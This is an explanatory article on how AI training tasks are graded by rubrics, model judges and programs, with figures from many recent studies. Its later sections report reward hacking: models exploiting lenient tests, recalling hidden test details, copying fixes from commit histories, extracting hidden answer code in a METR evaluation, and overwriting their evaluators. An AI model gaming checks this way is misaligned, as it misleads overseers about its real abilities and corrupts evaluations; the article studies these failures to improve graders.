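Most of the improvement comes from giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric. A model could write rubrics about as useful as the physicians' if it had reference answers, so experts may be able to write the answers and leave the rubrics to a model.

The exact weights seem to matter little. In a further test, full rubrics led to a score of 37.2 per cent, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8. Removing the criteria for faults left the score at 37.2, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the criteria for faults didn't help because language models are poor at predicting which mistakes to warn against.

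These comparisons favour rubrics to some extent, because HealthBench grades with rubrics. In the main HealthBench experiments, GPT-4o mini was also the judge in both training and testing, so a policy that had learned what this judge scores highly would do well. Training with rubrics also beat training with the judge alone on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions where these problems are less of a concern. The relative improvement there was only 7 per cent, compared with up to 31 per cent on HealthBench.

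### From medical questions to office work

In 2026, researchers applied rubric rewards to agents that search the web and write long reports. *Dr.Credit* (2026) restates the weighted average from *Rubrics as Rewards* but allows partial marks. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has the judge score each criterion from 0 to 4, and the rubric determines half of the reward. The rest depends on format, citations and use of the search tool. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 assignments and beat the best competing method by 3.8 points on one test of research reports and 3.2 on another. Developers also use rubrics for tasks where a program can check the answer. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a rubric can penalise faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

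Some of the gains are small. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that the mean rubric score on 81 test prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The responses became a third shorter, so the gain didn't come from covering more criteria with longer responses. However, the developers used the same 81 prompts to choose the best version of the model, which probably exaggerates the gain.

In *Agent-R²*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on office work. They began with work activities from O\*NET, found web pages describing how people carry them out, and collected real public files for each one. A language model then wrote the assignments, each with a rubric of about 15 criteria, and a stronger model produced reference deliverables. During reinforcement learning, the judge had the rubric and the reference files, and an attempt that produced no file got zero.

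The model's rubric score on GDPval's assignments rose from 32.4 to 45.3 per cent after it imitated 3,000 worked solutions, then to 51.0 per cent after reinforcement learning on 1,000 other assignments. Pan and colleagues used Qwen3.6-Plus as the judge in training and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the evaluation, so the model can't have gained merely by learning quirks that only the training judge has. Imitation helped most with documents and spreadsheets. For other outputs, such as audio and video, reinforcement learning added 6.1 points and imitation 5.0, although the training assignments concentrated on office files.

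Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI trained a much larger model, Kimi-K2.7, on 1,465 questions about long professional documents, with rubrics written by experts. In the first round, the model learned from a copy of itself that could see written feedback on an earlier attempt. Rubrics supplied the reward only in the next two rounds, which used reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Before training | After feedback round | After first rubric round | After second rubric round |
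|---|---|---|---|---|
| New document questions with every criterion met | 11.0% | 13.0% | 24.5% | – |
| Mean rubric score on 220 GDPval assignments | 0.571 | 0.742 | 0.703 | 0.746 |
| GDPval assignments with a score of zero | 54 | 10 | 29 | 10 |

Rubric rewards clearly helped with new questions of the kind used in training, but nearly all of the gain on GDPval came before the model had received any rubric reward. The GDPval result is further weakened because the same model served as judge in training and on GDPval, and because Mehta and colleagues discarded two of the final model's three evaluation runs. They did so because about 40 per cent of the attempts had stopped after a single message. Some of the original model's zeros came from attempts in which it worked out a complete solution but never saved a file.

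Answers can also score higher on a rubric while getting worse in other ways. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that answers became less appropriate as they covered more of the rubric.

### How accurate the judges are

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a test for model judges. Each of its 2,458 items contains a model's output, one criterion and a human label for whether the output meets it. The outputs are research reports in 1,615 items and records of coding agents at work in the other 843. The coding records are about seven times as long as the reports.

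The test uses balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones, so a judge that passes everything scores 50. Of the 18 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on research reports, with 94.7, and GPT-5.4 did best on coding, with 89.4. Human labels scored 94.5 on research reports and 90.5 on coding when compared with the final, reconciled labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as people.

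At those rates, a judge applying a 20-criterion rubric would make about one mistake if the rubric was for research and about two if it was for coding. The typical mistakes were accepting partial evidence as enough and adding requirements that weren't in the criterion. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were ambiguous or a matter of taste, about 6 per cent of the total, so judges would probably do worse on rubrics that still contain such criteria.

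A judge's accuracy also varies with the kind of criterion. Dücker and colleagues tested a judge that could open files and run code on their investment-banking rubrics. It was wrong on 9.2 per cent of criteria overall. Its error rate was 4.8 per cent for matching a stated figure, 15.4 per cent for tracing a value between two parts of a deliverable, and 16.1 per cent for visual presentation. A program could trace a value exactly if it were given the locations to compare, so a judge isn't necessarily accurate on checks that can be programmed.

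Asking a model judge about several criteria at once saves money but can reduce accuracy. In RuVerBench's coding items, every model that Peng and colleagues tested did worse when it had to mark four or five criteria together, often by more than ten points. Dücker and colleagues found little effect with their judge, perhaps because it could reopen the files while grading. Grading one attempt at each of their 24 assignments cost about $10 with 64 criteria at a time and $72 with four at a time. At those prices, grading eight attempts at each of 1,000 similar assignments would cost between about $3,300 and $24,000.

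### Screenshots and application state

When a task leaves its result in software, a developer can often choose between a program check and a model judge. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared both with human annotators' judgements of whether 120 completed runs in desktop applications had succeeded. The hard-coded verifier, a program that inspects the application, agreed with the annotators on 113 runs (94 per cent), and the model judge agreed on 95 (79 per cent). The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, at 97.3 to 92.2 per cent, but one wrong mark can reverse the verdict on a whole task.

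The model judge worked from the agent's record of its actions and from screenshots, and it could request more screenshots. Many errors are barely visible in a screenshot. If an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the screenshot looks almost the same, but a program that reads each cell finds one filled and one empty. Screenshots also miss text that has scrolled out of a terminal window and settings inside a collapsed panel. The verifier can read these from the application's own interface, its database or the saved file.

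Without repairs to its checking programs, the verifier would have been only about six points ahead of the model judge. Wei and colleagues ran 450 separate practice tasks and used a model's verdicts to look for mistakes in the programs. They traced 76 disagreements to the programs and fixed 68, which raised the verifier's agreement with people on the 120 runs from 85.2 to 94.1 per cent. They also left out 17 tasks that a program couldn't fully check, such as deciding whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes. A model judge with access to the screen may well do better on such tasks.

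A model judge doesn't have to rely on screenshots either. Dücker and colleagues compared their judge with one that read only text extracted from the changed files. On banking deliverables the error rates were similar, at 9.2 per cent for their judge and 10.3 per cent for the text-only one. On personal-assistant tasks, where success might depend on whether a message was sent or an appointment made, the rates were 5.3 and 21.8 per cent. The judges also differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that access to the application's state matters a good deal, even when a model makes the final decision.

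### When experts disagree

The limit that disagreement between experts sets for any judge can be calculated. If two experts give the same mark on a share $a$ of criteria, a judge can match both of them on those criteria but only one of them on the rest. Its average agreement with the two can be at most

$$a + \frac{1 - a}{2} = \frac{1 + a}{2}$$

GDPval's experts agreed with each other on 71 per cent of comparisons, which limits a judge's agreement with them to 85.5 per cent. A judge that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other is therefore still below the limit. The automatic grader agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time, well below the limit.

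How much experts disagree depends on what they have to decide. The figures below are Cohen's kappa values, which measure agreement after correcting for chance. Some are based on ratings by ten PhD-level annotators for *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of professional research reports.

| What two people marked independently | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Criteria for answers to legal and financial questions (Akyürek and colleagues) | 0.59 |
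| Criteria for research reports and coding records (Peng and colleagues) | 0.81 |
| Criteria for investment-banking deliverables (Dücker and colleagues) | 0.82 |
| Criteria for research reports, with partial marks (*DRBench Pro*) | 0.84 |

Agreement is lowest for legal and financial advice, even though the experts who wrote those criteria had instructions to make them objective. Many of the banking criteria include an expected figure, but a grader of legal advice may have to judge whether an answer applies the law properly to the facts. On 101 of these questions, GPT-4.1's marks had an average kappa of 0.61 with the two experts, about the same as the experts had with each other. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.54.

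Experts can also disagree about what belongs in the rubric. In Akyürek and colleagues' study, a second expert accepted 93.9 per cent of the criteria as valid. This is reassuring, but it's easier to accept a colleague's criterion than to come up with the same one. A stricter test would be to have two experts separately write rubrics for the same assignment, then check whether scoring a set of attempts with each rubric produces the same ranking.

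### Random and systematic errors

Two judges with the same accuracy can affect training very differently. Suppose a judge's errors are random, so that it passes an unmet criterion with probability $\alpha$ and fails a met one with probability $\beta$, whatever else the attempt contains. The expected mark is then

$$E[\text{mark}] = \alpha + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\, g$$

where $g$ is the correct mark, 0 or 1. With $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an unmet criterion gets 0.10 on average and a met one gets 0.95. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.85, but better attempts still score higher on average. Training becomes slower and noisier without changing direction.

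A developer can also reduce random errors by asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict. If each vote is independent and right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right 94 per cent of the time. Peng and colleagues found that three to five votes gave most of the benefit. The remaining errors were mostly ones the judge made every time.

Systematic errors don't average out. If a judge always accepts a mention of the affected residents as a description of how a cut would affect them, it will make that mistake in all five votes, so every memo that merely mentions the residents gets the extra points. Training then makes such memos more common.

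Some judges make most of their errors in one direction. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models on answers to 1,000 medical prompts. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly passed 37.1 per cent of all criteria and wrongly failed 1.0 per cent. The figures were 10.3 and 6.8 per cent for GPT-4o mini, and 4.4 and 3.0 per cent for GPT-5.

A judge's leniency is mainly dangerous when it depends on something the model can change, such as mentioning the right topic. If the judge added the same bonus to every attempt in a group, GRPO would subtract it along with the mean. An overall error rate doesn't show what the leniency depends on, so a developer has to look at which attempts the judge wrongly passes.

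Telling the judge to be stricter doesn't reliably help. When Peng and colleagues told judges to require explicit and complete evidence, Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding rose by 11.8 points, but Kimi K2.6's fell by 9.2. When Dücker and colleagues gave their judge written guidance on banking conventions, it marked criteria as unmet 2.2 percentage points more often. It caught more real failures but also raised more false alarms, so it didn't become measurably more accurate.

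Combining different models may work better. In RuVerBench, the errors of three leading models overlapped by an average of only 16 per cent on research reports and 21 per cent on coding. A majority vote among the three could therefore correct many mistakes that one of them makes consistently, at roughly three times the cost. It couldn't correct mistakes the models share, and a model trained heavily on the panel's scores would tend to find outputs that trigger them.

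## Turning judgement tasks into checkable ones

Developers who don't want to depend on a model judge can sometimes change an assignment so that a program can grade it. Wei made this point about answer keys, which make checking easy once somebody has prepared them. The share of checkable tasks therefore depends on how much work people do before training starts, and on how much an assignment can change before it no longer counts as the original task.

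### Preparing answers and planting values

The most direct method is to prepare a reference answer. *GraphForge* (2026) lists a collection called TaskCraft, which has reference answers for 36,000 tasks that use web and document tools. The method suits short answers best. According to *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), several attempts to extend it beyond mathematics and code used only answers of about ten words. Two good five-page reports on the same question may share almost no sentences, so a program can't grade one by matching it against the other.

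For longer work, a developer can choose some of the facts first and write the source files around them, as with the accounting errors planted in a clean set of books. In *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) plant rules as well as facts. Each of their fifteen tasks includes a short document of private conventions, which the instruction never mentions. In one task, the model calculates the cost of a product from its list of parts. The document sets an overhead rate of 12 per cent, compounded at each level of assembly, and counts a part with no price as free. A competent accountant could defend other choices, but only these give the planted answer. For example, a $100 part that goes through two levels costs $125.44 with compounding, but $112 if the overhead applies only once.

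The grader is a program that recomputes the right values independently and compares them with the model's, usually to within 0.0001. If $v_k$ is 1 when the output meets criterion $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$R = \prod_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

so one failure brings the whole reward to zero. A model that meets each of ten criteria 90 per cent of the time, independently, would pass only about 35 per cent of its attempts. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that such sparse rewards make reinforcement learning harder.

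Claude Opus 4.8 passed 51 of 75 attempts with the documents and none of 75 without them. On the parts-list task, it passed all five attempts with the correct document and none with a version that had three of the conventions wrong, so the graders do test whether the model applied these particular rules. The zero without the documents was largely to be expected, since nobody could guess most of the planted rules. Tian and colleagues concede that success shows whether a model can apply rules it has been given, which overlaps with professional competence but isn't the same thing.

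A model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the rules. A second model, Qwen3.6-Plus, failed every attempt at two of the tasks when it had to find and write files itself. It solved both in all 20 conversations when Tian and colleagues put the rules and data (a smaller set, for one task) directly into the chat.

### Recording the correct final state

When the work happens inside an application, the developer can record what the software should contain at the end. *UI-Mate* automates this. One model builds the starting state and a correctly completed state, and another writes a verifier from the task description without seeing how the first model reached the completed state. The verifier must score the starting state 0 and the completed state 1.

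Suppose the task is to move Tuesday's budget meeting to Thursday at three o'clock. A verifier that only checks for a budget meeting on Thursday would also pass a model that created a second meeting and left the first one in place.

The second stage of checks in *UI-Mate* uses two tests to find such verifiers. In the first, a model changes the completed state into a plausible mistake, such as the duplicate meeting, which the verifier must reject. In the second, the model reaches the goal by a different valid route, such as deleting the meeting and recreating it with the same guests, and the verifier must accept the result. If a verifier fails either test, the system repairs the task and reruns all the checks. These tests cover only the mistakes and alternatives that a person or model has proposed.

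### Rebuilding existing software

*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) proposes "replication training", in which a model writes its own version of an existing program, such as a command-line encryption tool, from a detailed specification. The grader compares the behaviour of the two programs. The existing program can provide the right answer for any input, so developers don't have to write an answer key.

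In principle, the copy either behaves identically or it doesn't. In practice, the grader can only try a sample of inputs, and Barnett and colleagues accept that writing thorough tests takes substantial engineering effort. They also call the tasks somewhat artificial, because programmers rarely have to reproduce software exactly. Somebody else has already decided what the program should do, which is often the hardest part of a real project. Barnett and colleagues expect the method to train strong coders who may still be poor at high-level management. (They were hiring engineers to build training environments, so they had a commercial interest in the idea.)

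### Scoring forecasts on past data

A developer can make a forecasting task checkable by asking about events whose outcomes are already known, such as last year's sales. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) does this with 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. For each question, the system picks a random date while the market was open and retrieves news headlines from before that date. The model reads the headlines and gives a probability, which a program compares with the actual outcome.

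The comparison often uses the Brier score, a penalty of $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability, so exaggerating confidence increases it. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.30 for a forecast of 1. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied the score to about 50,000 questions that require a written answer as well as a probability. Of the three rewards it compared, a combination of accuracy and the Brier score worked best.

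A single outcome is still a noisy grade. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess can be right and a well-supported forecast wrong. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that one outcome can properly score forecasts made on many dates, provided no forecast uses information from after its date. This gives a developer more training examples from each question, although the same chance outcome affects the scores of all forecasts on that question.

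Leaks are hard to rule out. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that resolved questions may already be in a model's pretraining data. As a precaution, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* excludes news articles from the month before a question resolves. Another option is to grade against the market's price at the time of the forecast, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) does. This reduces the noise, but the model also learns the market's mistakes. The price can leak too, and a later note to that paper reports eight cases (0.8 per cent) in which the news summary included the price or something close to it.

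### Turning experts' rubrics into code

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, convert messier work. Their benchmark has 100 office assignments, which took people 2.3 hours on average. They include reformatting papers, laying out slides and subtracting expenses from a balance. A program grades all of them, and Zhou and colleagues write it in five steps:

1. A language model drafts a rubric. Experts correct it, removing vague items and adding missing requirements.
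2. A coding agent turns the rubric into a checking program, then looks for mismatches between the two.
3. Experts inspect the program item by item. Where code can't reliably check a subjective item, they rewrite it as an observable property of the file.
4. Experts grade some of the models' work by hand and compare their marks with the program's on each item.
5. They trace each disagreement to its cause, which may be a bug, an ambiguous item, experts who read the item differently, or a valid solution that the program didn't allow for.

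In the third step, for instance, "the slides look professional" might become "no picture overlaps any text" and "all body text has the same font". Both criteria are easy to check, but ugly slides could still meet them.

An average assignment has about two usability checks, such as whether the file opens and the user can still edit it, and 20 items for the work itself. Each item is worth 1, 3 or 5 points depending on how hard it is to do, and damage to the file costs 1, 3 or 5 points depending on how hard it is to repair. The score is

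$$\text{Score} = U \cdot \frac{\max(0, S)}{S^{+}}$$

where $U$ is 1 if the file passes every usability check and 0 otherwise, $S$ is the total after penalties, and $S^{+}$ is the most points available. If a model earns 18 of 30 points and loses 6 for damaging a table, it scores 0.40. If the file won't open, it scores zero.

Zhou and colleagues repeat the process until the program's marks are "sufficiently aligned" with the experts', but they don't publish an agreement rate. Their results for human workers give some reason for concern, because work that experts had accepted still scored low. At least two people did each assignment, and an expert had to accept every submission, sometimes after revisions. The best submission for each assignment averaged only 27.79 out of 100, and 29 per cent of the assignments scored zero.

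The experts probably accepted some flawed work, and the programs probably also reject some good work. Zhou and colleagues say that their experts could not practically check every detail, so some errors must have got through. But if much of the gap comes from the programs rejecting good work, a developer who used them as rewards would train a model to avoid work that an employer would accept.

In Zeng, Chen and colleagues' *WorkFactory* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 31.43 on the same benchmark with different agent software. This is above the human figure, but it doesn't show that the model's documents were better than those the experts had accepted.

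The conversion also depended on leaving things out. Zhou and colleagues started with 1,715 proposals and kept 100, and they removed subjective requirements from the instructions before anyone wrote a rubric. Many proposals were dropped for reasons unrelated to checkability, such as being too short, so the 6 per cent that remained is not an estimate of how much office work is checkable.

### Converting an expense report

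O*NET lists compiling spending reports as a task of bookkeeping clerks. A developer could turn this into a checkable assignment about one company's March expenses.

The developer starts with the answer, a list of 40 valid expenses in three departments that add up to $18,240. A program generates a receipt for each. The developer then adds two duplicate receipts totaling $310 and a receipt for a personal purchase of $85, which the company's written policy excludes. A model that adds up all the receipts will get $18,635.

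The instruction requires a workbook with one total per department and a list of rejected receipts. The grader checks each total to the cent, compares the rejected receipts with the three planted ones, and confirms that the source files haven't changed. Following *UI-Mate*, the developer checks that the grader fails an empty workbook and passes the reference workbook. The grader must also fail a workbook that includes the duplicate receipts and pass one that lists the departments in a different order.

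This is a reasonable training task, and nobody has to read the reports to grade them. It leaves out several things that the clerk's employer might care about:

| Part of the original work | After the conversion |
|---|---|
| Deciding which categories and comparisons the manager needs | The instruction sets one total per department |
| Noticing spending that is allowed but odd, such as a $900 dinner | The files contain only the three planted problems |
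| Asking an employee about a missing receipt | Every receipt is in the folder |
| Deciding whether a laptop counts as an expense or as equipment | The developer leaves laptops out, or states the rule |
| Explaining why travel costs doubled | The report needs no explanation |

The developer can recover some of this by, for example, planting the $900 dinner and requiring the model to flag it. But if the instruction is only to flag unusual spending, a sensible clerk might also flag a $400 taxi fare, and the grader would mark that as an error. If the instruction is to flag everything over $500, the grader becomes reliable, but the model only has to apply a threshold.

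### The over-specification objection

The main objection to conversion is that it often removes the choices that require expertise. Pareto's *90% of human expertise is not verifiable* describes this from the point of view of a company that supplies training data. To get a task approved, the company's experts have to fit it to rigid criteria, which removes the points where they would have used judgement and rules out unusual but correct approaches. The article describes dozens of projects in which supposed tests of expert reasoning had become tests of following instructions.

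Pareto's 90 per cent is a rough average from its own projects, and Pareto sells expert labour, so it benefits if the figure is high. Its account of how tasks change is more useful, because the expense report shows the same change.

If the objection is right, the checkable share can rise without any more work becoming checkable. Suppose a job has ten parts and a program can check four of them. If the developer drops four of the other six when converting the job into an assignment, the checkable share rises from 40 to 67 per cent, but the program still checks the same four parts. Anyone who estimates the share from converted assignments therefore needs to know what the developers removed.

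Some conversions replace the task with a different one. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions, which a program can grade by checking one letter. The model then practises recognising a good answer, which may or may not help it write one. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) turns tasks such as summarising into a game in which players try to identify a "spy" among them. A program can check whether they found the spy, but a player's reward for the summary depends on how many suspicion votes it receives, so the players are still judging each other's work.

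*WorkFactory* measures a related problem, although its tasks are for imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues compared ways of generating professional assignments, using 5,000 tasks for each. When they explicitly planned the information each task required, far fewer tasks had missing or broken information. But the share that gave away part of the answer or allowed a shortcut rose from 1.9 to 3.4 per cent. They suspect that spelling out the steps led the system to put intermediate results into the request.

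They then had one model attempt each task and report what blocked it, and a second model repair the task. A separate review rejected any repair that removed essential work. In a task about choosing a supplier, for example, a repair could add a missing freight charge of $0.15 per carton but not a comparison of the suppliers' costs. The share of tasks with leaks or shortcuts fell to 0.8 per cent, and a model trained on the repaired tasks did better on GDPval's assignments. The repairs also fixed many other defects, so the improvement doesn't show how much the review contributed. But it does suggest that a developer can make a task more complete without doing the expert's part of it.

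Specifying an assignment in more detail can also make it more realistic. Employers have templates, naming rules and spending limits, and a clerk who ignores them has done the job badly even if the report is otherwise excellent. The objection is strongest when the developer adds a rule only because the grader needs one.

### Keeping a judge for the rest

A developer can grade part of a task with code and the rest with a model judge. For the expense report, a program could check the totals and the rejected receipts, and the judge could use a rubric to score an explanation of the rise in travel costs. This restores part of the original task without relying on the judge to check the arithmetic.

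The developer has to decide how much each grader counts. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants on mobile phones, gives the judge more weight when more of a task's requirements depend on the user's preferences. With a weighted average, a fluent explanation can make up for a wrong total. To prevent this, the developer can give a score of zero to any report with a wrong total and use the judge only for the others, much as *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* does with files that won't open.

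A grader that combines code with a judge can still be weak. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the code tests only surface features such as length, keywords and formatting, so the judge must assess nearly all the substance. The paper's fixed rules for combining scores also don't resolve severe disagreements between the graders.

The best evidence for combining the two scores is still the WorkForge experiment in *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents*, where using both worked better than using either alone. Its models learned by imitation, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would learn to exploit the judge's errors during reinforcement learning.

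The evidence for the objection has a similar gap. Pareto reports only experience, and Tian and colleagues did not train a model on their tasks. A fairer test would train two copies of a model on the same open-ended assignments, one on versions converted so that code alone can grade them and the other on versions with a mixed grader. Experts would then grade both copies' work on new, unconverted assignments. If the first copy did as well as the second, the choices that conversion removes would matter less for training than the objection implies.

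## Reward hacking when a program does the grading

When code grades a task, the reward no longer depends on a judge's opinion, but the code still measures a stand-in for what the employer wants. For example, the grader for a bookkeeping task might check that a company's ledger balances, because an imbalance means that something is wrong. A model can make the ledger balance by adding an unexplained entry for the missing amount, without finding the mistake, and training would then make such entries more common.

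*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a model can learn to exploit flaws in a grader from repeated reward feedback alone, without reading the grader's code.

### False passes and false fails

False passes, which reward bad work, affect training differently from false fails, which reject good work. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard task, all of them wrong, and the grader passes one. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so GRPO gives the passing attempt an advantage of about +2.6 and the others about −0.4. The wrong answer that passed therefore gets the largest advantage possible in a group of eight with a pass-or-fail grader.

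If only one of the eight attempts is right and the grader rejects it, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from its only success. If two are right and the grader rejects one, the rejected attempt gets −0.4, the same as the wrong ones, and the update makes that correct solution less likely.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic graders. It reports that programs for checking mathematical answers rarely accept a wrong one, but recognise only 86 to 93 per cent of correct ones on average. On general science questions, they recognise only 35 to 58 per cent. Correct answers are often rejected because of their format. For example, a program that compares text may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". Unit tests for code more often accept wrong solutions, because they try only a limited number of inputs.

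False fails can lower a trained model's score. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained with an ordinary rule-based checker scored 51.8, compared with 54.5 when the researchers corrected the false fails.

False passes can do far more damage if the model can trigger them at will. In controlled arithmetic experiments, a model trained with a grader that wrongly passed answers containing the word "python" reached only 0.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.6 per cent under a correct grader. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. Random errors do much less damage. Another model, trained with the rewards reversed for 40 per cent of the questions, still scored 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 per cent when trained without the errors.

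A low error rate before training therefore doesn't make a grader safe. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested graders that accepted numbers close to the right answer, some in both directions and others only above or only below it. The one-sided graders accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training but led to worse results, apparently because they pushed the model towards consistent over- or underestimation. A grader that accepts cost estimates up to 5 per cent too high, but none that are too low, could have the same effect.

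### The audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and a program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. OpenAI audited 138 of these problems for *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. At least 59.4 per cent had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required particular implementation details, such as a function name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that the description didn't include.

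Nearly all of these faults cause false fails, partly because of how OpenAI chose the problems. It audited the ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. That group is likely to include problems with unfair tests but miss those with lenient tests, which models usually pass. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 of the 500 problems, and the faulty ones it found make up about 16 per cent of the full set. The audit is good evidence that the tests reject correct work, but it shows little about how much wrong work they accept.

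OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 (27.4 per cent of the benchmark) broken. Engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 (34.1 per cent) broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, counted only unsolvable tasks and put their share at 15 to 24 per cent.

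This time OpenAI also looked for tests that let incomplete solutions pass. Such tests were the main fault in 4.1 per cent of the benchmark according to the agent review, and 9.4 per cent according to the engineers. Most of the problems were again overly strict tests or unclear instructions.

The best models had nevertheless passed 80.3 per cent of these tasks. If between 27 and 34 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed more than a quarter of the broken ones. Lenient tests could account for some of these passes. Models may have achieved others by guessing or recalling what the tests required. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release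 history.

Unfair tests can therefore encourage hacking as well as waste training. If a test rejects most legitimate solutions, the attempts that pass will tend to be those that contain a memorized detail, and the update reinforces the behavior that produced them.

Neither audit measured how often models deliberately exploit the tests, but there is other evidence. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated attacker searched for wrong solutions that SWE-bench Verified's tests would accept, and found one for 28.5 per cent of the tasks sampled. A model in training might not find these loopholes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes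 to the code. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees warned of the same shortcut in training environments.

Better tests wouldn't have caught the copying, because the copied solutions may well have been correct and the grader checks only whether a fix works. The developer has to remove the later history from the environment instead.

### How cheating affected METR's estimates

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found so much cheating that it could not measure the model's abilities reliably. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

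| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

All three estimates are for the same model, but the last is at least 24 times the first. The last is also the closest to what the scoring programs would report if nobody checked for cheating. METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, because it could perhaps have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most.

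METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, though it cautions that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate. Barber and Denain wrote that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the past year, but METR's result suggests that the improvement hasn't been steady. The result comes from a finished model, so it doesn't show which part of training, if any, taught the model to cheat.

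### How often models learn to hack in training

*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on programming tasks that they could pass by exploiting the test software, then tested them for hacking on HumanEval, a separate set of short programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's hacking rate rose from 4 per cent before training to 41 per cent after a stage of imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's rate was 3 per cent after imitation and 17 per cent after reinforcement learning, which suggests that reinforcement learning caused most of the increase.

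Reward hacking can be more extreme when the model can change the grader. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, a small model that could overwrite its evaluator ended up hacking in 99.9 per cent of attempts and solving only 1.2 per cent of the problems. In another study, where the model could overwrite the test software, only two of eight reinforcement learning runs led to hacking, so a developer can't conclude from one clean run that an environment is safe.

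These experiments gave models an obvious loophole. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the weak tests that come with an existing collection of programming tasks. Zhang trained ten copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps each. Five copies got their rewards from the original tests, about three per task. The other five got theirs from a different set of automatically generated tests, about 105 per task.

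The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On new tasks, though, the models trained with the larger test sets were only 0.20 points better, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and confirmed real mistakes in about 48 per cent. Some of the others failed only because of quirks in the extra tests.

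The false-pass rate didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that training was probably selecting existing errors rather than teaching the model to exploit the tests. Two other small models gave similar results, but larger models or longer training could behave differently.

Zhang's results probably differ from the collapse in the "python" experiment because some tricks work more widely than others. A missing test for one programming task rewards a wrong program that is useless on the next task. The word "python" worked everywhere, so every success reinforced the same behaviour. Real test suites can also have general loopholes. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) used an AI agent to audit ten benchmarks for AI agents and found that all of them could be hacked to a great extent, mainly because of design flaws that affected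 nearly every task in a benchmark.

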